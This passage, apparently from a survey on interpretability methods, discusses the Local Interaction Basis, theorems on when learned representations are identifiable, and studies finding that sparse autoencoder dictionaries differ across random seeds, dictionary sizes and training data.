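The squared error makes the learned dictionary depend on the ordinary dot product. Yao and colleagues point out that only rotations of activation space preserve this error in every case. In a residual stream without a normaliser, two networks that compute the same function could therefore lead to different dictionaries.

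### Effects on later layers

All of these methods ignore what the network does with the activations. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that takes this into account.

1. Find the principal components of each layer, drop those with almost no variance, and whiten the rest so that each has a variance of 1.
2. Starting near the output and working backwards, compute how strongly each feature of the next layer responds to a small change along each direction of the present layer. Do this for every input.
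3. Stack these responses into one large matrix and take its singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors are the new axes. Drop those with almost no effect on the next layer and scale the others by the size of their effect.

Suppose that the layer after the two-unit layer computes only the sine. Whitening makes the writing directions of the cosine and sine perpendicular and equally long. A change along the cosine's direction has no effect on the next layer, so the method returns one feature, the sine. Principal component analysis would return two mixtures. Because whitening comes first, an invertible change of a layer's axes also doesn't affect which features the method returns, apart from directions near a cut-off. (The last layer is an exception, since the method doesn't whiten it.)

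Bushnaq and colleagues compared this basis with principal components in five transformers trained to add modulo 113. In the middle layer, they counted about 14 principal components across the five networks that seemed irrelevant to later layers, but only 3 such features in the new basis. The new basis also needed fewer connections between features to keep accuracy above 99.9%, across attention in all five networks but across the MLP in only three.

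In four of the five networks, the new basis was no better than principal components at separating the frequencies. Bushnaq and colleagues took the ten leading features at each of three places in the network and counted those for which a single frequency explained more than 90% of the variance. The new basis had 13 to 18 of these per network. Principal components had 13 to 18 in four networks and 5 in the other. A likely reason is that a singular value decomposition has the same difficulty with ties. If later layers use several frequencies about equally, the frequencies can't be separated by the size of their effects.

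The method did better on a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. At each layer, one direction carried almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles, whereas principal components spread it over several. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each photograph's value along this direction with the average for its true category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation of the direction.

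In GPT-2 small, the four leading directions tracked a word's position in the text. Most of the others had no clear meaning, and principal components gave similar results. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form does not suit large language models. They deliberately assumed that a layer has no more features than units. If language models rely on superposition, no basis of this kind can separate their features.

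### What can be proved

The methods so far choose a basis by assumption. Identifiability theorems state which assumptions are enough to determine the variables.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models in which the probability of an output y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). In a language model, f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is the vector for the word y. If two models give identical probabilities, the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs a and b is also identical. Taking logarithms gives

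[g′(a) − g′(b)]·f′(x) = [g(a) − g(b)]·f(x)

where the prime marks the second model. If the activations have M coordinates and there are M pairs of outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, these equations can be solved for f′(x). The result is f′(x) = A·f(x), with one invertible matrix A for all inputs. Park and colleagues had used the fact that an invertible change at this place leaves the probabilities unchanged. The theorem adds that nothing else does.

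The condition requires at least M + 1 outputs. Language models such as GPT-2 easily have enough, with tens of thousands of tokens, but the modular-addition network has only 113 outputs and would need 129 for its 128 coordinates. Its predictions therefore can't determine the part of the final activation that the unembedding maps to zero.

Equal accuracy is not enough either. Two copies of this network with different key frequencies both give nearly all the probability to the right answer, but they divide the rest differently among the wrong ones. The ratios in the proof then differ, so the theorem is consistent with the fact that no linear map turns waves of one frequency into waves of another. In Roeder and colleagues' experiments, separately trained models came closer to being linearly related as data, network size and training increased.

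#### From a linear map to individual variables

The matrix A is as arbitrary as B was, so the theorem determines the space of variables but not the individual variables. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a further result for a classifier whose inputs are an invertible function of hidden variables. They assume that the logits of the true label probabilities are linear in these variables. Let n′ be the number of independent combinations of the variables that the labels depend on. If the layer has at least n′ units, its activations after the best possible training are linear in the variables, apart from anything that doesn't affect the output. If it has fewer, they are generally non-linear.

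Under stricter assumptions, each unit carries exactly one variable. There must be as many units as variables, and the activations and variables must be non-negative. Given the label, the variables must be independent and follow exponential distributions with the same entropy for every label. Among optimal solutions with the same fixed variance, training must find the one with the smallest activations. Non-negativity excludes rotations, which would make some activations negative. Mixtures with positive weights are still possible, but they have a higher average for the same variance and therefore larger activations. In simulations, units aligned with variables when both were non-negative, but not when the variables lay on a sphere or the network's output could be negative.

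Zhou and Klindt prove that sparse variables can be recovered even if there are more variables than units. Suppose that a layer of two units stores three variables along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and that at most one of them is active at a time. No reading direction returns the third variable without interference, but the activation (2, 2) occurs only when that variable is 2. With up to k active variables, the condition is that every set of 2k or fewer writing directions is linearly independent. Otherwise, two different settings of the variables, each with at most k active, could produce the same activation.

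This shows that the activations contain enough information to determine the directions, but not that an algorithm will find them. In the simulations, a decoder trained with the true variables recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which was not given the true variables, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time, and less when more were active. The waves in the modular-addition network take negative values and are not sparse, so neither result applies to them. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their argument is whether a true sparse process exists for natural data.

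#### When only a subspace is determined

Sometimes the data determine a subspace but not a basis for it. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a family of linear regression tasks that differ only along a few directions. Rotating the basis and adjusting the coefficients to match gives the same predictions for every task.

Researchers can test a subspace's causal role without deciding which variables it contains. Tang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a prompt with examples of a relation between words, then a corrupted version of the same prompt. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions from the intact prompt to the corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying all the other dimensions restored none of it.

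### Do sparse autoencoders find one correct dictionary?

A penalty that rules out arbitrary mixing can still have more than one best solution, and training may stop at different good ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. When each had about 131,000 dictionary vectors for a layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features.

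Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the size of the dictionary. Of 1,536 vectors trained on GPT-2 small, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half as large. Adding such vectors to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so it had missed information. The researchers then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 vectors of a large dictionary to test whether those vectors were elementary. A vector for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right vector from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance of the vectors, so it left out much of what distinguishes them.

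Sparsity itself can produce compound features. Leask and colleagues give the example of objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six vectors, one for each colour and each shape, can describe these objects with two active per object. With nine vectors, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one is active per object, so the description is sparser.

#### A theorem in favour of a unique dictionary

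Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of elementary features. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K out of M writing directions, with non-negative coefficients, that no small combination of these directions nearly cancels, and that the inputs cover every combination of K features at freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, any other exact dictionary of this kind needs at least K active features for some inputs, and at least 2K for some inputs if it has fewer than M directions. A dictionary with the same M and K contains the same directions, though possibly in a different order.

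The coloured shapes don't contradict this theorem, because they violate its last assumption. No object is both red and blue, and each colour and shape always has the same strength. If blueness and squareness varied separately in strength, a single "blue square" vector could not reproduce all the activations. Resolving the disagreement therefore requires knowing how freely features combine in real text, which the theorem can't establish.

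Peng and colleagues derive two predictions. A larger dictionary should keep the most common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features common in both sets of texts. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 vectors on the outputs of two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different data, 26 to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components.

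They also predicted that broad features that break up as a dictionary grows would eventually return, and a feature for words starting with "a" did. But the effect vanished when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features, so the breaking up may come mainly from too tight a limit on how many features can be active.

#### Which features recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with the same data in the same order. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5%. With more training, the share of these unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well.

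The features that recurred carried most of the information needed for the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable ones were active less often and mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Together, their directions lay in much the same subspace in different runs, which suggests that the runs differed in the axes they used for it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 20 of 100 true directions lay in one plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features effectively span about 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. The authors don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

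A control with an untrained GPT-2 supports using stability as a test. The untrained model had almost no stable features, although automatically generated explanations of its features could still score highly.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the features learned after 5 million tokens had a strict match in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% after 50 million.

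| Source | What differed between the dictionaries | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | random seed, 131,000 vectors | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | random seed, 16,384 vectors | 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million or 500 million tokens | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 vectors or any larger size | about 70% |
| Peng and colleagues | training texts | 26 to 59% |

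These percentages can't be ranked because they come from different models and matching rules. Ghosh and colleagues require the reading and writing directions to agree, while Gerasimov and colleagues compare only writing directions and count a cosine of 0.7 as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found that common features recur more often than rare ones. This is consistent with different runs sharing a core of frequent features, while the rarer ones depend on the run.

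Some of the instability may come from the training method. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of it to the encoder and decoder being separate matrices, and reports more stable dictionaries when training aligns them. It also warns that the apparent stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, came from starting every run with the same initial values.

### Using a dictionary that is not unique

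Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not as a universal list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues likewise advise choosing the dictionary's size to suit the task. Ghosh and colleagues' results support this view. Their SAEs trained on 5 million tokens shared almost no features with the reference SAE, but they were nearly as good at reconstruction and at finding a single feature that detects a given concept.

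The defence works for a claim about one direction, because researchers can test a direction from an SAE like any other. If they can read a variable correctly from it on new inputs, and changing the activation along it has the predicted effect, that result stands even if another dictionary divides the space differently. The defence doesn't work for claims about the whole list of features. The number of features in a dictionary is mostly the designer's choice, and a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks the variable, since a larger dictionary or one trained from another seed may contain it.

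Anyone who needs features that recur across runs can select for them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary of the usual size from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE.
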